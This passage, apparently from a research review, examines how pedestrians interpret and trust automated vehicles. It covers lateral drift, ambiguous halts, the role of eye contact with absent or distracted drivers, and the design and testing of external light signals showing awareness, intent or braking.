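Both differences were small, and neither appeared again when the participants repeated the manoeuvres as passengers in a simulator. Trust no longer rose at the parked car. At the zebra crossing, people trusted the AV more when it gave way, but this may be because the empty crossing always came first, just after a noisy start that seemed to surprise them. The participants also had nothing at stake when they watched from the footway, so their ratings of around 8 mostly reflect how competent the car looked.

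### Moving sideways

A car can also change its position in the lane. Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2021), in *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly*, argue that this may be easier to see than a change in speed. They cite an earlier study in which drivers had to show a pedestrian that they weren't going to stop. Most moved about half a metre away from the pedestrian.

In an online experiment run in 2020, people watched clips of an approaching car with an empty driver's seat and held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. In most clips the car drifted 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 m to one side within its lane. For half of the participants, it drifted towards them when it was going to yield and away when it was going to drive on. For the other half, the directions were reversed.

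The results from 1,104 people favoured a car that drifts towards the pedestrian when it yields. The farther a yielding car moved towards them, the more of them held down the key before it had stopped, and the more intuitive they found its behaviour. When the car was going to drive on, sideways movement made little difference to whether they felt safe. Sideways movement might therefore help people cross sooner in front of a yielding car, but it gives them little warning that a car isn't going to stop.

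When asked afterwards why the car had steered to the side, only about 34% of participants correctly explained that it was showing whether it would yield, and 10% blamed a technical fault or the driver. In an earlier pilot with 630 people, only 7% understood. Unlike the pilot, the main experiment asked after every clip how intuitive the car's behaviour was, which may have drawn attention to the steering.

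Participants also took a flashing turn indicator as a sign of yielding, although it was on just as often when the car drove past. Sripada and colleagues suggest that participants associated the indicator with a driver pulling over to park. This could be dangerous on a street, since a car that moves towards the kerb with its indicator on may be about to turn.

People prefer a self-driving vehicle to stop or slow for a pedestrian rather than steer around them at the same speed. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, showed 116 people in the United States and Canada sketches of a self-driving golf cart, with a top speed of about 15 km/h, in a shopping mall or airport. When a pedestrian was crossing the cart's path, participants rated a complete stop about 1.8 points safer than swerving at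 the same speed, and slowing about 0.8 points safer, on a questionnaire that researchers usually score from 1 to 5. When the pedestrian was a child, they rated a complete stop as both safer and more intelligent than steering around.

This doesn't contradict the results for drifting, because the yielding car in those clips braked as it moved over. But the survey used still sketches, which leave out most of what a pedestrian sees as a vehicle approaches.

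Golchoubian and colleagues also asked what people would do if the cart came up behind them. Those answering as pedestrians mostly chose to move out of its way, often because being followed made them anxious or because they feared it would hit them. People who step aside for an AV may therefore seem to accept it when they are afraid of it.

### When caution is hard to read

Gentle driving can hide an AV's intention, so the most cautious driving may not be best, even if pedestrians prefer cars that brake early and stop readily. Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, analysed overhead camera recordings of vehicles turning left at junctions with traffic lights in Washington, D.C. They searched for pedestrians who set off, slowed down and then sped up again while a turning vehicle was within 15 m. They found 23 such hesitations, 14 with human-driven vehicles and 9 with AVs.

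The AVs braked smoothly through the turn, while human drivers braked harder and often closer to pedestrians. In several of the nine cases, the pedestrian began to slow just as the AV entered the junction, although the AV had made no sudden movement. Elayan and Kontar suggest that the AV wasn't slowing visibly enough to look as if it would yield. Amann and colleagues' planner brakes conspicuously in ambiguous cases to avoid this problem.

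The hesitation counts can't be turned into rates without the number of times pedestrians met each kind of vehicle, although nine hesitations seem like a lot for a dataset with only 28 recorded AV tracks. The recordings also can't show why a person slowed down.

Even a car that is visibly braking may not be yielding to the pedestrian. In *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024), 30 people wearing headsets stood beside a road with cars queuing at a red light 34 m farther on. An approaching car slowed either to let them cross or to join the queue. With no light signal on the car, participants crossed in 57% of the trials in which it was slowing only to join the queue.

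In most of those crossings, people set off while the car was still about 40 m away, relying on the gap rather than misreading the car. The car's behaviour was ambiguous later, when it was between 39 and 6 m away. In that period, people set off in 11% of trials when the car was joining the queue and 21% when it was yielding, so they could partly tell the two apart, probably because the yielding car braked harder.

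#### Cars that halt without an obvious reason

A car that has already stopped can be harder to interpret than one that is slowing, because pedestrians can't tell from its motion when it will set off again. Barry Brown and two colleagues call this confusion the halting problem. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes their analysis of 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts filmed from inside self-driving cars.

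In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street without a pedestrian crossing. The car slows and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When they finally start to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and apologises. According to the uncertainty account, the family could see that the car had stopped but could not tell whether it would stay stopped.

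Brown wrote in The Conversation in January 2024 that the cars in these videos most often responded to unusual situations by stopping. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he describes similar trouble at four-way junctions in the United States. A self-driving car waits for a long time, sets off at the same moment as another car, then stops again, so other drivers can't tell whether it is going.

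A machine that stops suddenly can confuse the people around it. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed cleaning robots at a large European airport for six hours. When a robot stopped suddenly, people near it sometimes stopped too, and then did not know whether to go or wait for it to pass.

The videos are good evidence that ambiguous halts happen and of how they unfold, but not of how often, because enthusiasts choose what to film and post. None of these studies measured whether such halts lower trust, though that is a reasonable inference from the uncertainty account. In 2023, Brown linked the halts to growing opposition among San Francisco residents.

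Hannah Pelikan, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses, argues in the Stockholm University article that stopping is not always the safe option, because people have to respond to a stopped vehicle too. She wants vehicles to recognise when someone is making room for them and to go ahead promptly. For the family at the kerb, this would have meant the car driving on as soon as the adults waved. Once it had stood still for 11 seconds, they had good reason to think it was waiting for them, so it needed to stay there until they had crossed.

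## Does it matter that nobody is behind the wheel?

When the two adults at the kerb waved the car on, no driver was there to wave back. Pedestrians are often told to look for one; the US Department of Transportation, for example, advises them to make eye contact with approaching drivers to check that they have been seen. How much pedestrians lose when the driver's seat is empty depends on how much they now learn from drivers' faces and hands.

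### Eye contact and gestures in ordinary traffic

In November and December 2017, researchers watched people cross roads with a 50 km/h limit at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) reports 701 encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the same stretch of road at about the same time. No driver honked and two flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture, although observers could not record the driver's hands in about a third of the encounters. Most pedestrians (89%) looked towards the approaching vehicle.

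The observers had also planned to record eye contact, but gave up after trial runs because they couldn't tell for certain when it happened. The only figures on eye contact come from interviews with 144 pedestrians who had just crossed. Of these, 27% said they had used eye contact to show the driver that they meant to cross, and 27% said the driver had returned it. In Leeds and Athens, about half said they had used no information from the driver. Lee and colleagues caution that people may communicate more on slower roads, or when both sides have stopped and someone has to go first.

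People give eye contact a bigger role when asked about their habits in general. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 357 people for *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*. Of these, 66% said they try to make eye contact with the driver at a crosswalk without lights, and 79% believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to do so. The researchers then showed them photographs of a car, taken from adult eye height at distances of 5 to 30 m and in nine kinds of light, from sunshine to night. Half had to say whether there was a driver, and the other half had to say where the driver was looking.

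When asked whether there was a driver, participants answered "I can't see" about 60% of the time at 10 m and 90% of the time at 25 m. The driver's eyes were even harder to see, with 60% of answers "I can't see" at 5 m and 91% at 15 m. When participants did say where the driver was looking, they were right about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. Afterwards, only 53% still believed that pedestrians can make eye contact through a windscreen.

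AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that pedestrians decide from the car's motion and may later credit eye contact for the decision. This is convincing for people who cross early, because by the time they can see the driver's eyes, a car at 40 km/h is less than a second and a half away and it is too late to start crossing. It is less convincing for people who wait until the car has almost stopped, as many did in the simulator experiments. The car may then be only 3 m away, and they can keep looking at the driver while it stands there. The participants in AlAdawy's study also saw still photographs on their own screens, which probably show less than a person sees on the street, where reflections shift as the car moves.

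### The Ghost Driver study

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) tested what people do when a car seems to have no driver. At Stanford University in the winter of 2015, a driver disguised as a car seat looked out through dark see-through fabric and steered by the bottom of the wheel. The car carried imitation sensors and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". The team filmed 49 people where a car park exit crossed a pavement and another 18 at a traffic circle, where the team was mainly interested in cyclists.

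Nearly everyone passed in front of the car along a normal path. The researchers interviewed 30 people afterwards, of whom 24 said they had noticed there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself.

On the first day, the hidden driver drove conservatively. On the second, he approached faster, stopped later and then briefly moved forward again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Some people slowed down or stopped, and searched again for a driver. Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided going in front of the car, by walking around it. Only one person seemed upset, and that person said a human driver would have provoked a stronger reaction.

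The second day suggests that people look for a driver when a car's motion stops making sense. Dey and Terken (2017), whom AlAdawy and colleagues cite, likewise argue that pedestrians in ordinary traffic seek eye contact only when a car does something they did not expect, to confirm that the driver is aware of them.

The study is weaker evidence that an empty driver's seat makes no difference. The researchers did not film the same car with a visible driver, so they had to judge for themselves what counted as normal crossing. Pedestrians had the right of way at the car park, and the campus is in Silicon Valley, where people may be unusually comfortable with new technology. People can also cross normally while feeling uneasy. Some of those interviewed said they had not felt very comfortable or had kept an eye on the car as they crossed.

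### Cars with a distracted driver

Other experiments found pedestrians to be warier. *Evaluating Interactions with Non-existing Automated Vehicles* (Habibovic, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) describes a field experiment that compared a simulated AV with a car whose driver actively sought eye contact. *Pedestrians' road crossing behaviour in front of automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Homem de Almeida Correia and Hagenzieker, 2020) reports that pedestrians in this experiment were less willing to cross when the driver was distracted, and that eye contact made the encounter calmer. *How do we study pedestrian interaction with Automated Vehicles?* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes similar tests in which the person at a dummy steering wheel appeared to be asleep or absorbed in a newspaper. Pedestrians did not feel safe crossing in front of that car.

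What the researchers told participants may explain much of this. According to Razmi Rad and colleagues, participants in the 2016 experiment did not know that the car was meant to be automated, and they behaved as if it were an ordinary one. A pedestrian who sees the driver of an ordinary car reading a newspaper has good reason to stay on the kerb. The participants' caution around a seemingly careless driver is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a car that needs no driver.

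Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues (2018) varied both the driver's attention and the labels on the car in a Delft study, *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles: A Wizard of Oz experiment*. Twenty-four people stood beside a closed road while a car approached, steered by the passenger with a joystick. The person in the driver's seat either paid attention or did not, and in one condition was reading a newspaper. In some approaches with an inattentive driver, the car also had "self-driving" signs on the roof or on the bonnet and door. Participants indicated the smallest gap at which they would still start to cross, called the critical gap, and rated their stress.

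Neither measure differed reliably between the conditions, yet most participants said afterwards that the car's appearance had influenced them. Somebody always sat in the driver's seat, so the Delft experiment tested inattention and labels rather than an empty seat. Researchers still often cite its result alongside *Ghost Driver* as evidence that people treat driverless cars normally. Only about half of the participants thought the car ever drove itself. Each person also saw each of the 20 scenarios only once, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. For safety, nobody actually crossed. Sander van der Kint told the university's news site, Delta, that the set-up was not ideal and that the team wanted to repeat the experiment in a simulator (*How autonomous cars influence pedestrians' behaviour*).

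*Will pedestrians cross the road before an automated vehicle?* (Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports the virtual-reality experiment in Leeds in which the time gap and the car's yielding mattered most. Participants could actually cross the virtual road, and the cars had an attentive driver, a driver looking at his phone, or nobody inside. People set off slightly sooner in front of the distracted driver, and they reached the other side with less time to spare in front of the empty car. Neither result looks like caution, although hesitating before crossing would also leave people with less time to spare.

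At the end, the researchers showed the same participants pictures of the three cars. Participants rated crossing as less risky, and felt more able to do it, when the driver looked attentive. The pictures differed only in the driver, so the questions drew attention to that difference. During the crossings, participants also had a moving car to watch, and they mostly relied on its motion. The driver had only a small effect on crossing, even though the researchers had removed the car's windows so that reflections would not hide the driver.

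The disagreement may therefore have more to do with whether people see the car yield than with whether it has a driver. The Stanford car stopped for people who had the right of way, and on the first day its motion gave them little reason to want anything from a driver. People who rate a picture don't see the car move, so they don't get that reassurance.

### Do people notice an empty seat?

An empty driver's seat can worry pedestrians only if they notice it. Of the people interviewed at Stanford, 80% said they had noticed the empty seat, but stickers and imitation sensors drew their attention to the car, and the interviewers eventually asked them outright whether they could tell that there was no driver. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which reports another field study with a seemingly driverless car, suggests that few people would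 have noticed without such props.

Failing to see a driver is also different from seeing that the seat is empty. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) cites a test by Hensch and colleagues in which 79% of participants correctly said that a car had no driver. When the driver was not hidden, only 52% said there was one, presumably because of glare on the windscreen. Some of the 79%, and some of the 80% at Stanford, may therefore have been unable to see into the car.

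Berge and colleagues tested whether people notice a missing driver with less prompting, although their participants were cyclists. In November and December 2022, 37 people rode repeatedly past a Toyota that approached their path at about 10 km/h and stopped about 1.5 m short of it. In half of the encounters, the driver was disguised as a car seat. For the first four rides, the researchers did not mention that the car might drive itself. In interviews afterwards, 30% of the cyclists mentioned the missing driver without being asked.

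The researchers then explained that the car was sometimes automated and asked the cyclists to call out whether they saw a driver. On these four rides, the cyclists were right 93% of the time. People can evidently see an empty seat in a slow, nearby car when they know to look for it, but when they have no reason to look, most either miss it or don't think it worth mentioning. The 93% doesn't contradict the photograph results, because the cyclists could wait until the car was close before answering. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the road in front of the car while it was far away and towards the windscreen as it came nearer.

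These figures don't apply directly to pedestrians. A pedestrian at the kerb doesn't have to steer and can look for longer, so she might notice more. But on a 50 km/h road, the car would be close for much less time before passing her. Where robotaxis carry conspicuous sensors and company markings, she may also recognise one long before she can see inside.

Recognising a driverless car can change what people do without making them afraid. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) reports a field study of 130 people in the Netherlands, in which pedestrians changed their behaviour when they met a car with a hidden driver. According to Berge and colleagues, pedestrians seem to look at driverless vehicles for longer out of curiosity. The cyclists in their own study said they were curious but felt safe, and wanted to know whether the car was driving itself.

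### A person in the seat who isn't driving

Some AVs will have a person in the driver's seat who is not driving. In *Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle*, Sahaï, Labeye and colleagues (2022) asked 462 French-speaking pedestrians to imagine standing at a crosswalk as a car approached. In one scenario, the car was an ordinary one with an active driver. In the others, it was an AV, and the person in the driver's seat was driving it, watching the road while it drove itself, or doing neither. Participants rated how often they would seek eye contact, from "never" to "always", both to show that they wanted to cross and to decide whether to go.

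Respondents were less inclined to seek eye contact with a person who was neither driving nor watching the road. This makes sense, since such a person can't return their look, but it doesn't show that they would feel safe without eye contact, or that they would cross. The questionnaire also described what the person in the seat was doing, which respondents would have to make out through the windscreen on a real street.

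Eye contact with a person in an AV may mislead a pedestrian, because the car may not have detected her even if the person has seen her. Rothenbücher and colleagues warn that pedestrians may wrongly assume that anyone in the driver's seat is operating the car.

### Information or reassurance?

In most crossings, the main thing pedestrians seem to lose when there is no driver is reassurance. When they decide early whether to cross, they usually can't see a driver's face, and gestures are rare at any distance. Still, people want some acknowledgement. Merat and colleagues report interviews with 664 pedestrians and cyclists in Greece, France and Switzerland who had encountered slow automated vehicles. Of the messages such a vehicle might give, they gave the highest rating to one showing that it had detected them. Some eHMIs are designed to give this message.

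Older people may want somebody in charge more than younger people do. In a two-day field study by Empa, a Swiss research institute, older pedestrians looked for eye contact with a responsible person and were more afraid of the driverless vehicle, while younger people had more confidence in it or were barely impressed (Swisstech, *How people on foot react to automated vehicles*). In another hidden-driver study, some pedestrians gestured to a car with no visible driver, apparently to show that they wanted to cross or to thank it (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, *I, AV*, 2023). Thanking a car gives a pedestrian no information, so at least some of these gestures must come from habit or courtesy.

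Pedestrians also lose a way to get a driver to stop. The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* describes a 2015 field experiment by Guéguen and colleagues in which drivers were more likely to stop for a pedestrian who looked them in the eye. This could work even when reflections hide the driver, because the driver can still see the pedestrian's face. Rothenbücher and colleagues argue that people won't need to stare down an AV, since it follows its programming whatever they do, but this is reassuring only if the AV is programmed to stop.

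Without a driver, pedestrians probably do lose useful information when a car is close, slow or stopped. They can then tell little from its motion about what it will do next, whereas a driver could wave them across. The people at Stanford looked for a driver when the car stopped and then crept forward, and a clear sign that the car would wait could have helped the family at the kerb. None of these experiments measured how much a nod or a wave helps in such a stand-off. Drivers rarely gestured in Leeds, Athens and Munich, but their gestures could still matter a good deal if they made them mostly when neither side knew who should go first.

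## Do lights and messages showing awareness or intent raise trust?

When a driver and a pedestrian are each waiting for the other to go, the driver can wave the pedestrian across. An external light or message (eHMI) on an AV might do the same, but what a pedestrian can conclude from it depends on the signal. A signal that the car has detected her doesn't mean it will stop, because it may have the right of way or be too close to stop. Some designs show only what the car is doing at that moment, such as braking.

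| Signal | What a pedestrian can conclude if it is accurate | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Driving mode ("I am driving myself") | Nobody in the car is controlling it | Whether it has detected her or will stop |
| Awareness ("I have seen you") | The car has detected her | Whether it will stop |
| Braking ("I am braking") | The car is slowing now | Why it is slowing, and whether it will go on to stop |
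| Intent ("I am giving way") | The car plans to stop for somebody | Whether that person is her, and how long it will wait |

Pedestrians can read more into a light than it is designed to show. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues, 2018) tested a light that showed only the car's driving mode and intent. Some participants said it showed that the car had noticed them, and one compared it to eye contact. They had some grounds for this, since a car that is giving way to a pedestrian must have detected her. But a pedestrian could get hurt if she assumes that a car that has detected her will give way.

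### Experiments that separate the signals

In *External HMI for self-driving vehicles* (Faas, Mathis and Baumann, 2020), 59 participants encountered a simulated driverless vehicle, either at a junction without traffic lights or in a parking lot. The vehicle had no external human-machine interface (eHMI), a driving-mode signal alone, or a driving-mode signal combined with signals of awareness, intent or both.

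Participants trusted the vehicle more and felt safer with any of the eHMIs than with none. Most of the gain came from the driving-mode signal, even though it doesn't show whether the car will stop. Participants said the signal explained why nobody was driving, so it seems to have reassured them about the missing driver. That is a doubtful basis for trust, because the same signal would be just as reassuring on an AV that brakes badly.

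Adding an awareness signal to the driving-mode signal brought no further improvement in how people felt, and it made traffic flow worse. Participants regarded the awareness signal as a gimmick. With an intent signal added, people said they felt even safer and rated the vehicle as more intelligent and transparent than with the driving-mode signal alone. But Faas and colleagues don't list trust among the extra gains from intent, and traffic flow did not improve. Every eHMI included the driving-mode signal, so the experiment can't show what awareness or intent would do alone.

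The poor result for awareness is hard to reconcile with the interviews in Greece, France and Switzerland, where people rated a message about detection above all others. People who live among robotaxis also say they want to know that a car has detected them. The results may differ because such a message is valuable to people who doubt that the car's sensors work but redundant to people who assume they do. People may also ask for a message that makes little difference to them once they have it.

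### How much trust an intent light adds

In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether one intent signal could work for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists. Forty people aged 21 to 30 took each role in turn in virtual reality. In half of the scenes, the driverless car had a cyan light band on all four sides that pulsed slowly when the car was giving way. After each scene, participants rated their agreement with two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", from 1 to 5.

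Mean trust was 3.72 with the light and 2.97 without it. Perceived safety, on a scale from −3 to +3, was 1.62 with the light and 0.64 without. These averages combine all three roles, but the effect of the light on trust did not differ reliably between roles.

A gain of three quarters of a point is large on a five-point scale, and the design probably inflated it. The introductory texts in the appendix explain the signal, although Colley and colleagues write that they left it unexplained to see whether people would understand it unaided. Before scenes with the light, participants read that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. Before scenes without it, they read that the vehicles would not communicate through a display. Because they read one of these texts before every scene, participants could guess which version the researchers expected to do better. As pedestrians,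 they also read that one of the vehicles would stop for them. It always did, so they never saw a light that was wrong.

The greater trust did not make pedestrians step out sooner. Participants playing drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds earlier when the AV had the light, while cyclists entered 1.4 seconds later. The road layout may explain the result for pedestrians. They had to cross two lanes, and the human-driven cars in the far lane did not stop, so pedestrians could not decide when to cross from the light on the AV in the near lane alone. Some participants also complained that the signal came too late, when it was already fairly clear that the car was stopping. The researchers recommend switching it on when the car is 3 to 5 seconds away.

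#### Signals that resemble a driver or a traffic light

Other designs imitate what pedestrians already rely on. Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier (2023), in *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, compared three of them in an online survey of 731 people. The first showed arrows and pedestrian symbols on LED bands on the car. The second was Alfy, a talking avatar of a professional driver, shown on the windscreen, that smiled and opened its arms when it was safe to cross. The third was a row of roadside poles with lights and loudspeakers, which could detect pedestrians and stop a car if something went wrong.

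The LED bands, the avatar and the poles all increased trust compared with an AV that had no such system. The avatar did better than the LED bands, and the poles did best overall. The poles' advantage fits the treadmill experiment, in which traffic lights raised trust in the cars, since both poles and traffic lights give pedestrians something to rely on besides the car's own decisions.

However, respondents never encountered any of these systems in person. They watched sequences of images while a narrator explained how each system worked, so they were rating descriptions of systems working as intended. They did not have to make out an avatar through a windscreen, which is about as hard as making out a driver.

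### When the light stays off

Once pedestrians know that AVs light up when they give way, they can take an unlit AV as a sign that it is not yielding. The Dresden video experiment *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* tested two lights. For some participants the light meant "I am braking", and for others "I intend to yield to you". Both lights helped people recognise that the car was yielding. When the car failed to yield, the light stayed off, which made the failure more noticeable.

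Participants repeatedly took the braking light to mean that the car was yielding to them when it was braking for some other reason. The intent light did not have this problem, yet participants rated the two lights equally well as products. A designer who chose between them based on user ratings would therefore miss a difference that matters for safety.

Trust fell sharply after the car failed to yield. A light that stays off can therefore warn a pedestrian about a particular approach, but it doesn't keep her from losing trust in the car if it then drives past her.

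#### A brake light on the front

A front brake light is the simplest braking signal. Like the lights at the back, it comes on when the car starts to brake and goes off when braking ends. Inventors patented similar devices in the 1920s. The light's message is true for everyone who sees it, whereas "I am yielding to you" is true for only one person or group. The car also doesn't need to detect and interpret its surroundings to use the light.

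Eisele and Petzoldt (2023), in *Effects of a frontal brake light on pedestrians’ willingness to cross*, showed online videos of an approaching car to people in Germany and analysed the answers of 48 of them. The car either kept its speed, at 30 or 50 km/h, or braked to a stop. Each clip ended when the car was between 45 and 1.5 m away, and participants rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 10. One group saw cars with a magenta brake light on the front and knew what it meant. The other group saw the same cars without it and never heard of such a light. Averaging the published ratings over speeds and distances gives these figures:

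| | Car braking | Car keeping its speed |
|---|---|---|
| With a front brake light | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Without one | 5.2 | 4.0 |

Participants rated their willingness to cross, not their trust in the car. They were more willing when the light was on and less willing when it was off, which is what a useful signal should achieve. The result for the unlit light is uncertain because it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and the analysis appears to have treated each person's two ratings of a clip as if they came from two people. With 48 participants in two groups, the error term should have 46 degrees of freedom, but the paper reports 94. Counting the ratings this way would make a borderline result look stronger than it is. The effect of the lit light is about twice as large and more likely to hold up.

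In these videos, a car that braked always stopped at the pedestrian, so the light could not mislead anyone. Eisele and Petzoldt say that misreadings were beyond the scope of their study. Such misreadings occurred in the other Dresden experiment, and they are likely on real streets, where cars also brake for bends, junctions and queues.

Front brake lights may also affect how people judge cars that don't have them. In a 2018 video experiment that Eisele and Petzoldt describe, people recognised braking considerably earlier when a car had the light. But when only some cars had it, people took longer to recognise that the others were braking than when no car had it, seemingly because they were waiting for the light. While cars with and without the light share the road, a pedestrian might therefore hesitate in front of a car without one, even when it is stopping for her.

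Researchers are also developing eHMIs that adapt to the pedestrian's behaviour. *TransCAVE-E* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality test of an eHMI that estimates whether the pedestrian intends to cross. It made decisions about 13% more efficient and, when the car was not yielding, cut unnecessary messages by 40%. Fewer messages mean less distraction, but they also make a blank display harder to interpret, because it may mean that the car isn't stopping, has classified a message as unnecessary, or has failed to detect the pedestrian.

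### Showing how confident the car is

When an AV's confidence that a pedestrian wants to cross is low, it could show this so that the pedestrian relies on it less. *Uncertainty on Display* tested two ways of doing so in virtual reality with 26 people aged 18 to 34. The car approached at night on a two-lane street with no crossing. In one version, a screen on the front read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%, and the car braked smoothly. In the other, the car had no such screen and showed its confidence by braking unevenly. When its confidence was high, it slowed from 11 to 4 m/s, sped up to 6 and then stopped. When its confidence was low, it slowed to 2 m/s, sped up to 7 and then stopped. In every version, the car projected a green zebra crossing onto the road when it stopped.

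The idea for the uneven braking came from research on robot arms, in which a pause or a jerky movement can look like hesitation. Seven participants read it as hesitation or uncertainty. Others thought the system had an error, or the car was changing its mind or confused. The braking pattern conflicts with what braking and acceleration already mean to pedestrians. A car that slows and then speeds up again normally looks as if it has decided to go first, and this car sped up more the less confident it was. Some participants also found the changes in speed hard to notice in the dark.

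The percentage on the screen was also unclear. Six participants took it as a measure of how accurately the car had detected them, seven as the car's confidence or certainty, and four as the battery level.

People trusted the car more with the screen than with the uneven braking, and more at 90% than at 20%. But the screen came with smoother braking and an awareness message, either of which could have raised trust by itself. One participant said the words increased trust while a figure like 20% raised doubts. In interviews, 12 people said they would trust a driverless car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said less. One felt insecure about crossing even at 95%.

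The experiment also can't show that the display would help people calibrate their trust. The car stopped every time, whether it showed 20% or 90%, so people who trusted it less at 20% were underestimating it. To test calibration, researchers would need to use a car that stops less often when it shows a lower number, and check whether people learn to wait when the number is low.

### Do the benefits survive outdoors?

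Habibovic and colleagues tested their intent light in two small experiments with a right-hand-drive Volvo. The real driver sat on the right, and a person at a dummy steering wheel on the left read a newspaper when the car was supposedly driving itself. A strip of LEDs above the windscreen lit only in the middle to show driving mode, and the lit section widened when the car was about to yield.

In the first experiment, nine people stood at the kerb of a dead-end street and imagined being at a zebra crossing. The car approached at about 12 km/h. Its light strip widened when the car was 45 m away, about 7.5 seconds before it started braking at 20 m. Three people said they would start crossing before the car had stopped, compared with one when the light was off.

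In the second experiment, 24 people crossed the roadway in a parking garage and rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5. As the car approached, the median rating was 3 if the car was "automated" without the light, and 5 if it had the light or a driver was visibly in charge. When the car was already standing still, the median was 4 for the "automated" car without the light and 5 in the other two cases.

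The light seems to have fully restored people's sense of safety, but the driver's newspaper probably caused part of the loss, as in the other tests with a distracted driver. The researchers had also taught everyone what the signals meant. Before that, eight of the nine people in the first experiment had noticed the light, but none of them could interpret it. Both experiments measured perceived safety or willingness to cross, so they are only indirect evidence about trust.

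#### Awareness and intent on the same car

The European research project interACT fitted a car with lights to signal awareness and intent. A cyan band around the car pulsed slowly to signal intent. To show awareness of a pedestrian, only a short segment of the band lit up, and it moved along the car to follow her. A directional lamp in the windscreen could also shine at her to show that the car had detected her.

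*Go Ahead, Please!* (2022) tested these signals at the Technical University of Munich, on private grounds where other road users were present. A driver disguised as a seat drove the car, and a cover story hid the purpose of the study. The 30 participants, mostly students, each encountered the car 12 times. When the car was 7 m away, it began to brake and any signal came on.

People set off earlier when the whole band pulsed, with or without the lamp, than when the car had no signal. The awareness segment alone did not make them set off earlier, but all three designs received good ratings for acceptance and perceived safety, with no significant differences between them. Faas and colleagues found roughly the same pattern, in which people liked the awareness signal but did not cross sooner because of it. The result for the pulsing band is encouraging because the researchers explained the signals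 only at the end, although over 12 encounters participants had time to work out that the light went with stopping.

*Go Ahead, Please!* also summarises earlier interACT tests, whose results were less consistent. In a BMW simulator, the intent band improved crossing times only after people had learned what it meant. On a test track in Munich, the designs did not change when people crossed, and few participants noticed the lamp. At a Fiat research centre in Turin, the lights may not have affected crossing decisions, but the awareness segment in particular seemed to make people more confident in the car. In a Leeds simulator, people set off sooner with the pulsing band than with no signal, but sooner still when the car flashed its ordinary headlights, perhaps because they already knew what that meant.

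Hensch and colleagues surveyed passers-by who encountered their light bar in a parking garage at the university in Chemnitz. According to *Go Ahead, Please!*, these people understood the signals poorly and found them only partly trustworthy, although they thought such lights were useful in general. Their answers are probably a better guide to how pedestrians would react when they first see a signal on the street than ratings from people who have just had it explained.

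#### A car that really drove itself

Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a real self-driving car at a crosswalk on a university campus in Spain, with a backup driver at the wheel. An LED strip on the front bumper was red while the car cruised at 30 km/h and turned green when it started to brake. The car braked either gently from 40 m away (0.86 m/s²) or harder from 20 m away (1.73 m/s²). In a first run, it drove through without stopping so that participants wouldn't assume it always gave way.

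The 32 participants stood with their backs to the road, turned round on request and crossed when they chose. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they had been that the car would stop and yield. The table shows how many of them answered 6 or 7:

| | No light | LED strip |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 15 | 26 |
| Harder braking | 10 | 17 |

People said they were more confident with the light whether the car braked gently or late, but the light made them step into the road earlier only when the braking was gentle. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the risk people saw in the car's motion outweighed what the light showed.

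This is the best evidence that a light can affect both confidence and crossing in front of a real AV, but it doesn't show which message caused the effect. Participants knew that green meant the car had detected something in its path and was "acting accordingly", which mainly conveys awareness but also suggests intent. Because the strip turned green exactly when braking began, it also worked as a front brake light. Even the harder braking was mild, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a light on a car that brakes very late.

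### Colours and rules

Designers have few colours to choose from, because traffic already uses most of the obvious ones. Habibovic and colleagues ruled out red because it is prohibited on the front of a vehicle, green because people associate it with traffic lights, blue because emergency vehicles use it and amber because service vehicles do. They settled on a yellowish white. The interACT project chose cyan, which had become the usual colour for new lights on AVs, as did Colley and colleagues. The Spanish team used red and green because people already connect them with stopping and going. Their red strip would not be allowed on an ordinary car if the prohibition that Habibovic and colleagues describe applied.

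A green strip can also work as an instruction, even if the designer only meant it to describe the car, because pedestrians normally take a green light to mean that they may go. Habibovic and colleagues argue that an AV should never signal people to cross, because it may not detect a danger from another vehicle. In Colley and colleagues' experiment, for example, cars kept coming in the far lane while the AV gave way. Not all designers have followed this principle. A patent Google obtained in 2015 describes a flashing stop sign on the car door and a robotic hand for signalling to pedestrians.

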